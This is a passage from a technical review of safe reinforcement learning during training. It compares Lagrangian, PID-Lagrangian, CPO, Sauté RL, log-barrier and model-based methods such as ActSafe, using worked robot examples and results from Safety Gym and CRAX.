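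They require that, with high probability, the system's true behaviour lies within the model's margins for every state and action in every episode. This is stricter than what people often mean by "well calibrated", for example that a network's 95 per cent intervals contain the truth 95 per cent of the time. In an episode of 1,000 steps, about 50 of those intervals would be wrong, and an agent seeking high rewards may be drawn to the places where the network underestimates the danger.

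Wendl and colleagues note that designers can correct the margins after training the model. But this correction relies on data mostly from places the agent has already visited, while safe exploration depends on the margins in new places. Their good experimental results suggest that the method can tolerate some error but don't establish that the margins meet the theoretical requirement.

The Lipschitz constant L presents a similar difficulty, because the robot can't rule out a steeper change ahead from the changes it has seen so far. Suppose the corridor robot estimates L from the first three squares, where the temperature rises by at most 4 °C per metre. With L = 4, a reading of 41 °C in square 2 gives a worst case of 43 + 12 = 55 °C for square 5. Square 5 is actually at 68 °C, so the robot would certify a square that destroys it. A designer could choose L = 20 to be careful, but the robot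 would then stop at square 2.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* describes setting such a constant as an additional critical choice in many current methods. It proposes using the statistical model's own margins to decide what is safe, which removes one constant but still requires the margins to be right.

Some costs have no finite Lipschitz constant. In Safety Gym, the default cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot crosses the edge of a danger area. A designer can avoid the jump by using a signal that changes gradually, such as the distance to the nearest edge, but the robot must then be able to measure that distance.

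More state variables make the problem harder, because fewer situations are similar to one another. Plaut and colleagues' bound on total regret grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

All of these proofs also depend on a correct cost signal. They allow for random measurement errors, which average out, but not for a consistent error. Suppose the corridor thermometer always reads 10 °C too low. The robot reaches square 4 and reads 49 instead of 59. With a margin of 2 °C, the worst case for square 5 is 61, so the robot stays out. Collecting more readings then makes it less safe, because it narrows the margin to half a degree, calculates a worst case of 59.5 and enters a square that is actually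 at 68 °C.

Some deep learning methods need less prior knowledge but learn about danger from actual failures. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) assumes only that the environment signals when a catastrophic failure has occurred. In building B, a robot with no other information would get that signal only after opening the door.

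## How are safety during learning and sample efficiency connected?

An agent can do harm on every step it takes in the real environment, so the total harm in training depends partly on how many steps it needs. If it takes N steps and a share ρ of them are unsafe, the number of unsafe steps is

H = N × ρ

In the OpenAI experiments of 2019, a 10-million-step run of the wheeled robot had 250,000 unsafe steps if it just met the limit, an average rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues trained Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo, for 100 million steps. At the same rate, a Doggo run would have 2.5 million unsafe steps, ten times as many, while meeting the limit equally well.

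If an agent learned the same task in a tenth of the steps, and the same share of those steps were unsafe, it would do a tenth of the harm. For this reason, many researchers who want agents to learn safely in the real world also work on sample efficiency.

### Which steps an agent saves

The rate usually changes during training, so it matters which steps a faster method saves. Suppose the wheeled robot spends its first million steps learning to drive, and 16 per cent of them are unsafe. It spends the other nine million refining its routes, and 1 per cent of those are unsafe. The table compares this run with two faster ones, each of which halves one phase and leaves the rates unchanged.

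| Run | Unsafe steps, early phase | Unsafe steps, late phase | Total | Length of run | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160,000 | 90,000 | 250,000 | 10 million | 0.025 |
| Late phase halved | 160,000 | 45,000 | 205,000 | 5.5 million | 0.037 |
| Early phase halved | 80,000 | 90,000 | 170,000 | 9.5 million | 0.018 |

Halving the early phase removes 32 per cent of the harm and 5 per cent of the steps, while halving the late phase removes only 18 per cent of the harm and 45 per cent of the steps. The run with the shorter late phase has a worse cost rate than the original despite doing less harm, because it has fewer safe steps to average with the early ones. Comparisons of methods that need different amounts of training should therefore include the total harm as well as the cost rate.

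A cautious agent reduces ρ, but it may need a larger N. If caution lowers the wheeled robot's rate from 0.025 to 0.01 and doubles the training to 20 million steps, the total falls from 250,000 to 200,000. If caution triples the training instead, the total rises to 300,000. Caution reduces the total only if it lowers the rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the training.

### When caution slows learning, and when it speeds it up

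An agent that stays away from dangerous areas collects little data about their edges, and the best routes often run along those edges. It may also avoid the clumsy movements it needs to practise.

The Doggo results may be an example. Plain PPO learned to walk and collect goals. PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts an adjustable penalty for cost, had about a fifth of PPO's cost rate on the Doggo tasks, but its average return was zero to the precision reported, even after 100 million steps. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained methods struggled to learn safe walking, although these methods could steer the simpler robots safely. The penalty may have discouraged movement before the robot could move well, but the experiments don't establish this.

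Tomilin and colleagues found something similar at the hardest level of Walker Pathway, a CRAX task in which a two-legged robot must place its feet between hazards. Agents that trained under the constraint from the start became too cautious and used little of their allowed cost, while those that trained without the constraint for the first half later made better use of the allowed cost. This helped the final policy, but it is not a way to learn safely, because the robot had to ignore the hazards for half its training.

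Caution can also make learning faster. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) tested this on a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. The agent gets a reward only when the pole is up and the cart is near the centre of its track, and it incurs a cost when the cart goes too far out. The paper's method, ActSafe, explored only with policies it predicted to be safe, and it learned the task with a million steps of exploration. OPAX, which explores wherever it is most uncertain and ignores cost, failed after a million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million.

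In this task, the limit kept the cart near the only place where it could earn a reward, whereas OPAX also explored parts of the track that didn't matter for the task. If the reward had been at the end of the track, the same limit would have kept the cart away from it. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that separate rules about what not to do are a form of prior knowledge, which tends to make learning more efficient by narrowing the search. However, this helps only if the narrower search still includes good policies.

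### Why an agent that discards its data keeps meeting danger

Suppose the wheeled robot learns with PPO, which discards each batch of data after use, and avoids every danger area for a whole batch of 30 episodes. This batch contains no costs to offset the higher reward for taking a shorter route through a danger area. After a few updates, the robot starts driving through danger areas, incurs costs and learns to avoid those areas again.

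Ray and colleagues consider this a basic limit of model-free methods without a replay buffer, which have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Their claim is slightly too strong, because the network's weights still reflect old batches after the data are gone. But later updates can overwrite what the agent learned, and without the data it can relearn it only by repeating the mistake. Ray and colleagues name methods with memory and methods with learned models as the most interesting alternatives.

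The difference is largest for rare hazards. If the robot meets a certain hazard in one episode in 1,000, a batch of 30 episodes has about a 3 per cent chance of containing an example, while a replay buffer with the last 1,000 episodes has a 63 per cent chance.

Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO and PPOLag with SAC and SACLag, two off-policy methods that use replay buffers. SACLag, which penalises cost in much the same way as PPOLag, finished within the cost limit on all four tasks. It earned more reward than PPOLag on two tasks, including Humanoid Height (4,988 against 2,719), and less on the other two.

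These results don't show whether memory reduces harm during learning, because every method trained for the same 500 million steps and the comparison covers only the final policies. The memory was also short, since the buffer held only the latest million steps from 2,048 simulated robots running in parallel, or about 488 steps from each. An accident early in training soon dropped out of the buffer, although the agent replayed each step 16 times on average.

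Fast simulators reduce the incentive to save steps. On one CRAX task, PPO completed its 500 million steps in 13 minutes, while SAC took 41 minutes because learning from stored data uses the graphics processor less efficiently. A researcher short of computing time would choose PPO. On a physical robot, each step can do damage and takes the same time whichever method is used, so a method that needs fewer steps is worth the extra computation.

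### Fast learners in CRAX

CRAX provides a direct comparison of learning speed and violations. Tomilin and colleagues measure speed by reward efficiency:

RewEff = (average return over the whole of training) ÷ R*

R* is the best final return that any of the constrained methods reached on the task, where the final return is the average over the last tenth of training. Suppose two agents both finish with a return of 20, the best on their task. One has returns of 4, 12, 20, 20 and 20 in five equal parts of training, and the other has 0, 4, 8, 12 and 20. Their average returns are 15.2 and 8.8, and dividing these by R* gives reward efficiencies of 0.76 and 0.44.

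P3O learned fastest on average but was usually the least safe during training. Its mean reward efficiency over the eight tasks was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID, and it learned faster than both on five tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation (the average excess over the cost limit, as a share of the limit) on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except Point Circle.

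The two scores are related because reward efficiency includes reward from policies that break the limit. In Humanoid Velocity, for example, a humanoid can earn a lot of reward by running too fast in the first half of training. Some of P3O's lead may come from such reward. A score that counted only reward from policies within the limit could rank the methods differently.

PPOPID had nearly the same efficiency as PPOLag, but exceeded the limit by less on every task where either method exceeded it. This suggests that an agent can avoid some violations without learning much more slowly. FOCOPS was the most efficient method on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach but barely learned on three of the other tasks.

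Sample efficiency alone does not make an agent safe. But all four methods are on-policy and need a great deal of experience. The researchers tested no methods with learned models, which can be much more sample-efficient, so the comparison does not show whether an agent that needed a hundredth of the steps would do less harm overall.

### Moving the mistakes into a model

A model-based agent can make many of its mistakes in its model, where a collision uses computing time but damages nothing. Between drives with the real robot, it tests policy changes in the model and keeps those with good predicted rewards and costs.

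For robots with cameras, agents such as ActSafe learn a world model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. This is faster than predicting every pixel.

The predictions are sometimes wrong, and searching for a good policy makes the errors more dangerous. Suppose an agent considers 100 risky policies, each with a true expected cost of 30, and the limit is 25. The model's cost predictions are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. By chance, about 16 of the policies will appear to be within the limit. If these policies also earn more reward than the safe ones, because they take shortcuts, the agent will choose one of them.

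A margin reduces this danger. If the agent requires a predicted cost of 20 or less, it accepts about two of the 100. But it now also rejects a safe policy whose predicted cost is 22. A better model needs a smaller margin, so an agent that collects data efficiently can reduce its margin sooner.

### How ActSafe works

Like OptPess-LP in the previous section, ActSafe starts with a policy known to be safe and certifies others as it collects data. To check a new policy, it takes the highest plausible cost of the known policy and adds the most that the two policies' costs could differ, given how differently they act. If the sum is within the limit, ActSafe adds the new policy to the safe set.

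Suppose the known policy's worst plausible cost is 12 according to the model, and the cost of a new policy could differ from this by up to 15. The total of 27 is above the limit of 25, so the agent cannot use the new policy yet. More episodes with the known policy reduce the model's uncertainty, and the worst plausible cost falls to 8. The total is now 23, so the agent has established that the new policy is safe without ever running it, and can start using it.

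To make this happen quickly, ActSafe ignores the task at first. During an exploration phase, it chooses the safe policy that is expected to pass through the states where the model is least certain:

maximise E[u_1 + u_2 + … + u_T], subject to (highest plausible J_c) ≤ d

Here u_t is the model's uncertainty about the result of the action at step t. In the next phase, ActSafe maximises the expected return under the same constraint. An agent that pursued reward from the start could stay with familiar policies and never learn enough to show that better ones are safe.

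Under assumptions like those in the previous section, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy meets the expected-cost limit. They also prove that, after a finite number of episodes, ActSafe finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach safely. Their bound on that number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound is far too large to be a useful estimate of how many episodes ActSafe needs.

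In experiments on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, a version of ActSafe close to the theory incurred no cost during exploration, which lasted only ten episodes per task. A version that used the model's best estimate and ignored its uncertainty did incur costs, even though it learned from data in the same way. However, the cautious version ended with a lower return.

### LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and ActSafe on camera images

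Calculating the safe set exactly is impractical for a neural network with 750,000 parameters, the size of ActSafe's policy in the camera experiments. ActSafe therefore trains several world models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It adds this disagreement, multiplied by a number λ, to the predicted cost at every step.

If a policy has a predicted cost of 15 and a total disagreement of 4, its adjusted cost is 19 with λ = 1 and 27 with λ = 3. The agent would use the policy in the first case and reject it in the second. The designer has to choose λ, so the proof no longer guarantees safety. The models' predictions can also agree and all be wrong, for example if the training data came only from a dry floor.

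Yarden As and colleagues compared ActSafe with two other agents that learn world models from camera images. LAMBDA, which As and others published in 2022, uses the same type of world model as ActSafe. It maximises reward under the constraint from the beginning, without a separate phase for enlarging the safe set, and enforces the constraint with a penalty that changes during training. SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a more recent version of the world model, and the comparison included its BSRP-Lag variant.

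| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training budget | 5 million steps |
| Initial period with no penalty for unsafe behaviour | 200,000 steps |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps |
| Cost limit | 25 per episode |
| Unsafe steps if the whole run just met the limit | 125,000 |

On the Safety Gym tasks with a simple robot called Point, ActSafe violated the limit much less than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and an older model-free method called CPO. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe, and BSRP-Lag generally did worse than either of them on both reward and safety. The results were similar for Doggo, although As and colleagues left out the box-pushing task because all the other methods failed at it.

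Five million steps is half the number used to train the Point robot in the 2019 experiments and a twentieth of the number used for Doggo. At the same cost rate, a Doggo run of that length would have 125,000 unsafe steps instead of 2.5 million. The comparison between the two studies is rough because the agents had different sensors and the software had changed, but it suggests that learned models can considerably reduce the amount of real experience needed.

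ActSafe normally enforces the cost limit with a barrier, a term that grows steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit and so pushes the policy back before it crosses. To test how much this method mattered, As and colleagues replaced the barrier with LAMBDA's changing penalty. The agent then failed to stay within the limit throughout training, even though it had the same initial data, so a good model was not enough to keep it safe. The barrier did reduce the reward slightly.

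As and colleagues estimated each policy's cost from 50 sampled episodes, so these results don't give the total harm done in training.

That total would have to include the initial period, which As and colleagues imagine taking place under supervision. This period lasts 200,000 steps, or 4 per cent of the training. If 6 per cent of those steps were unsafe, they would add 12,000 to the total, about a tenth of what the limit would allow for the whole run.

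### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings and takes no real steps in training. The recordings might come from people driving the robot or from an earlier agent. N is then zero for the new agent, but not necessarily for whoever made the recordings. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets that contain both safe and unsafe episodes. Offline learning adds no harm if the recordings come from ordinary operation, but if someone let a robot crash to create the dataset, the harm has only moved to an earlier stage. Either way, researchers can use the same data to train and tune hundreds of agents without any further accidents.

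FOCAL learns from the recorded accidents. It estimates the return of each action and, separately, the worst violation that could follow. It trains the policy to increase the return in states where the agent can still avoid every violation, and to make the violation smaller in states where one has become unavoidable. In both cases, the policy has to stay close to the recorded actions, because the estimates are unreliable for actions that haven't been tried.

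*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead removes every episode that exceeds the cost limit. The agent then learns to imitate the safe ones, given the cost it may still incur. Few recorded episodes have a cost close to the limit, so the agent would have little guidance for the budget it will have in use. The method, called B2R, therefore changes the budget labels. If the limit is 25 and a safe episode had a cost of 10, B2R adds 15 to the remaining budget at each step, so that the episode appears to start with a budget of 25. The recorded states and actions stay the same.

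Su and colleagues use a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10 to show why this helps. A policy trained only on recordings of driving at exactly that speed kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. With B2R, the policy also learned from slower driving and stayed safely below the limit.

Su and colleagues report that B2R met its limits on 35 of 38 tasks, and Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL did so on all the tasks they evaluated. Both studies tested finished policies, so these results concern safety at deployment. They make offline learning a promising way to obtain the safe starting policy that methods such as ActSafe require, but an offline agent can learn only what the recordings contain.

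### When online learning begins

To do better than the recorded behavior, the agent has to try actions that are rare or absent in the recordings. Its estimates are least reliable for those actions, so the start of online learning is risky even if the offline policy is safe. The real environment may also differ from the one in the recordings.

As and colleagues tested a similar change, using a simulator instead of recordings. They trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then continued training in another with different motor gearing and floor damping. The agent adapted safely with both its barrier and its allowance for uncertainty, but sometimes exceeded the limit after the change without them. The allowance also reduced the reward in some cases, and it needs to be larger when the first simulator is less accurate. The experiment used five seeds and fairly small changes,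 so it is limited evidence about real robots.

The starting policy has to be safe as well as competent. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues also started the constrained methods from a policy that had learned the hardest level of Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task, without any constraint. All except FOCOPS finished above the cost limit, although they had the second half of training to correct the unsafe behaviour. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, instead keeps a cautious prior policy available to take over during online learning.

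A safer starting policy can also make learning faster. Suppose the wheeled robot starts online learning with an offline policy whose expected cost is 20, and episodes in which it explores have an average cost of 60. With a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, it can explore in one episode out of eight. If the offline policy's expected cost is 10, the robot can explore in three out of ten. To collect 1,000 exploratory episodes, it needs 8,000 episodes in the first case and about 3,300 in the second. The average cost is 25 per episode in both cases, so the robot accumulates about 200,000 unsafe steps in the first and about 83,000 in the second.

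## Can constraints on policy updates keep learning safe?

If the robot's first policy is safe and every update produces another safe policy, the robot is safe throughout training. Several methods try to choose such updates, and they differ in how they detect that an update would take the cost over the limit.

### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost has to guess λ before training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried several values in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, using a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. When λ was 1, it maximised its reward but incurred very high costs, and when λ was 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

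The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the penalty has to be ten times as large to produce the same policy.

Even with a well-chosen penalty, the agent can pass through unsafe policies as it learns. In the first section's example, a penalty of 0.2 makes short detours the best choice, with a score of 14 − 0.2 × 20 = 10. But suppose the robot starts parked, with a score of 0, and first learns to drive clumsily, with a return of 8 and a cost of 30. This policy scores 8 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the agent chooses it over staying parked, even though its cost is above the limit of 25. Ray and colleagues argue that constraints solve both problems, provided that the agent also meets them while it explores, which the algorithm has to ensure.

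### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It combines reward and cost in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The agent looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible, while λ, which cannot be negative, moves in the direction that makes L smaller. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, λ can keep growing until that policy is no longer attractive. If a policy is within the limit, λ falls towards zero and only the return matters. The two come to rest at the best policy within the limit, and training approaches it by repeating three steps:

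1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its cost, J_c.
2. Change λ to λ + K × (J_c − d), or to 0 if the result is negative. K sets how fast λ changes.
3. Update the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c, treating λ as fixed.

In this invented example, the policy starts out safe, with a cost of 5 against a limit of 25. K is 0.005 and λ starts at 0. Without a penalty, each update would raise the cost by 20, because the robot learns to drive faster and more directly. The penalty reduces that change by 100 × λ, so the cost stays steady when λ is 0.2.

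| Policy | Expected cost | λ after step 2 | Change in cost from the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | +20 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.10 | +10 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.25 | −5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.38 | −18 |
| 6 | 33 | 0.41 | −21 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.34 | −11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

The penalty λ is still zero when the cost reaches the limit, and it starts to rise only after the robot has run a policy with a cost of 45. λ keeps rising until policy 6 because the cost is still above the limit, and by then λ is so high that the cost falls to zero. As λ falls, the cost rises again and exceeds the limit a second time at policy 11.

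Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoots of this kind in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Researchers have proved that Lagrangian methods eventually reach a safe policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that these proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. The robot may therefore run many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

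A designer could start with a large λ instead. When Achiam and colleagues set it to 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agent stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. A high starting value also offers no lasting protection, because λ falls while the agent is safe. In the Ant task, the Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 updates. Then the robot learned to run, and the cost shot up faster than λ could increase.

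### Damping the penalty with a PID controller

In the Lagrangian method, λ depends on the sum of all past differences between the cost and the limit. Engineers call this integral control and know that it tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues therefore borrowed the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard device for keeping a machine at a set speed or temperature. It calculates λ from three terms:

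λ = K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂, or 0 if the result is negative

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of these differences (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term, Δ, strengthens the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and weakens it as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term, ∂, can raise the penalty while the cost is still within the limit but climbing. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

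The next table repeats the example, with each K that is in use set to 0.005.

| Expected cost of policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only (Lagrangian) | 5 | 25 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 33 | 11 | 0 |
| With proportional term | 5 | 25 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| With all three terms | 5 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 23 |

The highest cost falls from 55 to 45 and then to 40, and the later swings are much smaller, but all three versions exceed the limit. The full controller has more policies above the limit than the ordinary method (five versus four), although its total excess is smaller.

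Stooke and colleagues measured safety during learning directly, by adding up the cost above the limit for all policies in a run, using the data the agent learned from. On four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced this total for a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. On one task with the four-legged robot Doggo, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a person watching the robot more time to step in.

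That Doggo task had a limit of 200 per 1,000-step episode, eight times the limit Ray and colleagues used. The experiments are good evidence that a PID controller reduces violations, but Stooke and colleagues don't claim that it prevents them. They left a more rigorous analysis to later work.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method Achiam and colleagues proposed, predicts the cost of a new policy before the robot runs it. From the latest batch of data, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more return or cost the action leads to than the current policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Steering towards a danger area, for example, has a positive cost advantage. The algorithm then solves this problem:

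maximise the estimated gain in return, subject to

J_c(π_k) + estimated change in cost ≤ d

D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the current policy, π is the proposed one, and D measures how much their action probabilities differ on average. The policies that meet the second condition form the trust region. This condition is needed because the estimates come from states the current policy visits, and a very different policy could take the robot to other states.

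Suppose the current policy has a cost of 22 and the limit is 25. If an update would raise the return by 3 and the cost by 5, CPO predicts a cost of 27 and rejects it. CPO can accept an update that would raise the return by 2 and the cost by 2.5. It calculates the penalty from scratch for each update, so the penalty doesn't lag behind the cost as it does in the Lagrangian method.

When no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. If the limit is 25, the current cost is 55, and each step can reduce it by 10, the robot still has to run policies with costs of 45 and 35 before it gets back to the limit.

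### Why the CPO guarantee breaks

Achiam and colleagues prove that a more cautious version of this update would keep every policy within the limit, provided that the first one is. It adds a safety margin that grows with the difference between the old and new policies. But the margin can be so large that the agent hardly learns, so they replaced it with the trust region. The guarantee for this version is weaker:

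J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Costs are discounted, so each step counts γ times as much as the one before. ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the new policy to exceed the cost limit by up to 140. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

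Even the weaker guarantee assumes exact values for the costs and advantages. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, note that CPO's guarantee relies on exact gradients, whereas a real agent has to estimate them. Suppose a policy has a true average cost of 30 per episode, above the limit of 25. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 and the agent averages 30 episodes, the policy has about an 18 per cent chance of appearing to be within the limit. For large networks, CPO also solves a simpler, approximate problem in which reward and cost change linearly near the current policy. A final check shortens any step that breaks the constraints, but it relies on the same estimates.

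To compensate for these errors, Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. In their experiments, with five or ten seeds per task, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. Most of the published curves show the cost with this estimate included, but in a separate test the tightening almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

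This result did not carry over to Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain the difference. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) addresses one weakness of CPO by optimising for reward and then projecting the policy back to the constraint. Each update then has a solution, but the predicted cost still depends on estimates.

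### Giving the policy its remaining budget

All of these methods limit the average cost, so an agent can offset very unsafe episodes with safe ones. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found that this happened even in a simulated double pendulum with no randomness in its movement. CPO and a Lagrangian agent met the limit on average by favouring reward when the pendulum started in some positions and safety when it started in others.

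Sauté RL instead adds the remaining cost budget to the state. With z_t as the budget left at step t,

z_0 = d and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

where c_t is the cost at that step. A robot with 20 units left can take a short detour, while one with 2 left can take a wide one. An ordinary policy cannot make this distinction if everything else about the two situations is the same. Once the budget falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step instead of its normal reward. Costs are never negative, so an episode is within the limit exactly when the budget never falls below zero.

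Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the limit in every episode with probability one, provided such a policy exists. This is much stricter than a limit on expected cost. But in practice the penalty has to be finite, and a larger one isn't always better. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unsafe episodes on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and above produced new ones, probably because of numerical problems.

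The proof concerns the best policy, not the policies the agent runs while looking for it. The agent may have to exceed its budget many times before it learns to conserve it. Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté RL does not currently address violations during training. In their main tests, with five seeds and usually 100 episodes per policy, they found no violations on a single pendulum and a few in Safety Gym. Those tests measured safety at deployment, and Tomilin and colleagues found that the method failed to achieve even this on the fast humanoid in CRAX.

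### Barriers that act before the limit

A log-barrier method gives the agent this objective:

B(π) = J_r(π) + η × log(d − J_c(π))

The difference d − J_c is the slack, and η is a small positive number. As the slack shrinks to zero, the logarithm falls without bound. This affects each update in the same way as a penalty of η ÷ slack per unit of cost. With η = 1, the penalty is 0.05 when the slack is 20, 0.2 when it is 5 and 10 when it is 0.1. The penalty therefore rises before a violation, whereas the Lagrangian penalty rises afterwards.

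This is not enough to keep the agent safe, because a large update could jump straight over the limit. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the size of each step so that at least half the slack remains. Their method, LB-SGD, uses this rule:

step length ≤ s ÷ (2g + √(s × M))

Here s is a cautious estimate of the slack, g is the highest plausible rate at which the cost changes along the step, and M is a known bound on how quickly that rate can change. If the agent measures a slack of 10 with an error of up to 2, then s is 8. With g = 3 and M = 2, the step can be at most 8 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.8 long. The cost then rises by at most 3 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 3.04, which is less than half of the 8 units available.

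Ni and Kamgarpour apply LB-SGD to CMDPs. They prove that, with high probability, every policy in a training run meets the expected-cost limit and the last policy is close to the best one. The proof needs several things:

- The agent starts with a policy known to be within the limit, with some slack. If the slack is negative, the logarithm doesn't exist.
- The designer knows M. For neural networks, Usmanova and colleagues consider it easier to estimate than the Lipschitz constants in earlier versions of the method, but they accept that it can be overestimated, which makes the steps smaller than necessary.
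- From every policy near the limit, some change to the weights moves it away from the limit at a minimum rate.
- The policy keeps enough randomness to explore. Common policies for choosing among separate actions fail this condition as they become deterministic.

The agent also needs a lot of data near the limit. In Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of episodes needed for an accurate update grows as 1 ÷ slack⁴, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many episodes. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best return grows roughly as 1 ÷ ε⁶, compared with about 1 ÷ ε⁴ for a similar method that guarantees safety only on average. Halving ε therefore requires about 64 times as much data instead of 16 times as much. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration, but they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

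In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed safe without anyone adjusting its step size. Two other methods also stayed safe after the researchers tuned their step sizes by hand, but on a real robot that tuning could itself cause accidents. Usmanova and colleagues report that LB-SGD also reduces violations in a larger reinforcement learning problem.

In the ActSafe experiments, a barrier also kept a deep network safer during training than a Lagrangian penalty did. But ActSafe relied on a learned model too, so the experiments do not test Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee.

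### Which methods promise safety throughout learning?

Ni and Kamgarpour compare the guarantees proved for several related methods. "Averaged zero" violation means only that the average cost over all policies in training is within the limit, so safe policies can offset unsafe ones. A "last iterate" guarantee covers only the final policy.

| Method | Strongest promise | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
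| Lagrangian | Safe at convergence, if λ changes slowly | Overshoots and oscillations in most Safety Gym tasks tried by Stooke and colleagues |
| PID-Lagrangian | No new safety proof | Smaller total violations on four Safety Gym tasks |
| CPO | Bounded excess after each update, given exact estimates | Close to the limit in its original tests, poor results in Safety Gym |
| Sauté RL | Best policy safe in every episode, given an infinite penalty | No claim of safety during training |
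| LB-SGD | Every policy within the expected-cost limit, with high probability | Safe in a grid world, fewer violations in a larger problem |

Only LB-SGD has a proof of safety during learning for an agent that must estimate everything from its own data. It also has the least evidence from large neural networks, where the constants it requires are hard to know and the number of episodes it needs may be impractically large. CPO is also meant to keep the agent safe during learning, but its practical version has no useful guarantee. The PID-Lagrangian method has the best direct evidence of reducing harm in deep reinforcement learning, and it suits tasks where some violations are acceptable.

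Even LB-SGD limits only the expected cost of each policy. A robot with a slack of 5 can still drive into a danger area on its next step, because none of these methods checks individual actions before the robot carries them out.

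## Can overriding unsafe actions keep learning safe?

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, so it can keep the robot safe while the policy is still poor. The same loop runs at every time step:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as driving forward at full speed.
2. A check predicts what would follow.
3. If the prediction is acceptable, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter alters it, perhaps to half speed, or replaces it with an action from a fallback policy, such as braking.

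The check usually has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose the robot moves 5 centimetres per step at full speed and needs 30 centimetres to stop. A filter that predicts only the next position would approve full speed until the robot was within 5 centimetres of a danger area, when it would be too late to brake.

### Where the check comes from

A designer can derive the check from a formal model of the environment. In shielding, a 2018 method by Alshiekh and colleagues, the designer writes safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. Shields rely on a simplified model with a finite number of states, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). Someone has to build this model, but if it is right, the check is reliable.

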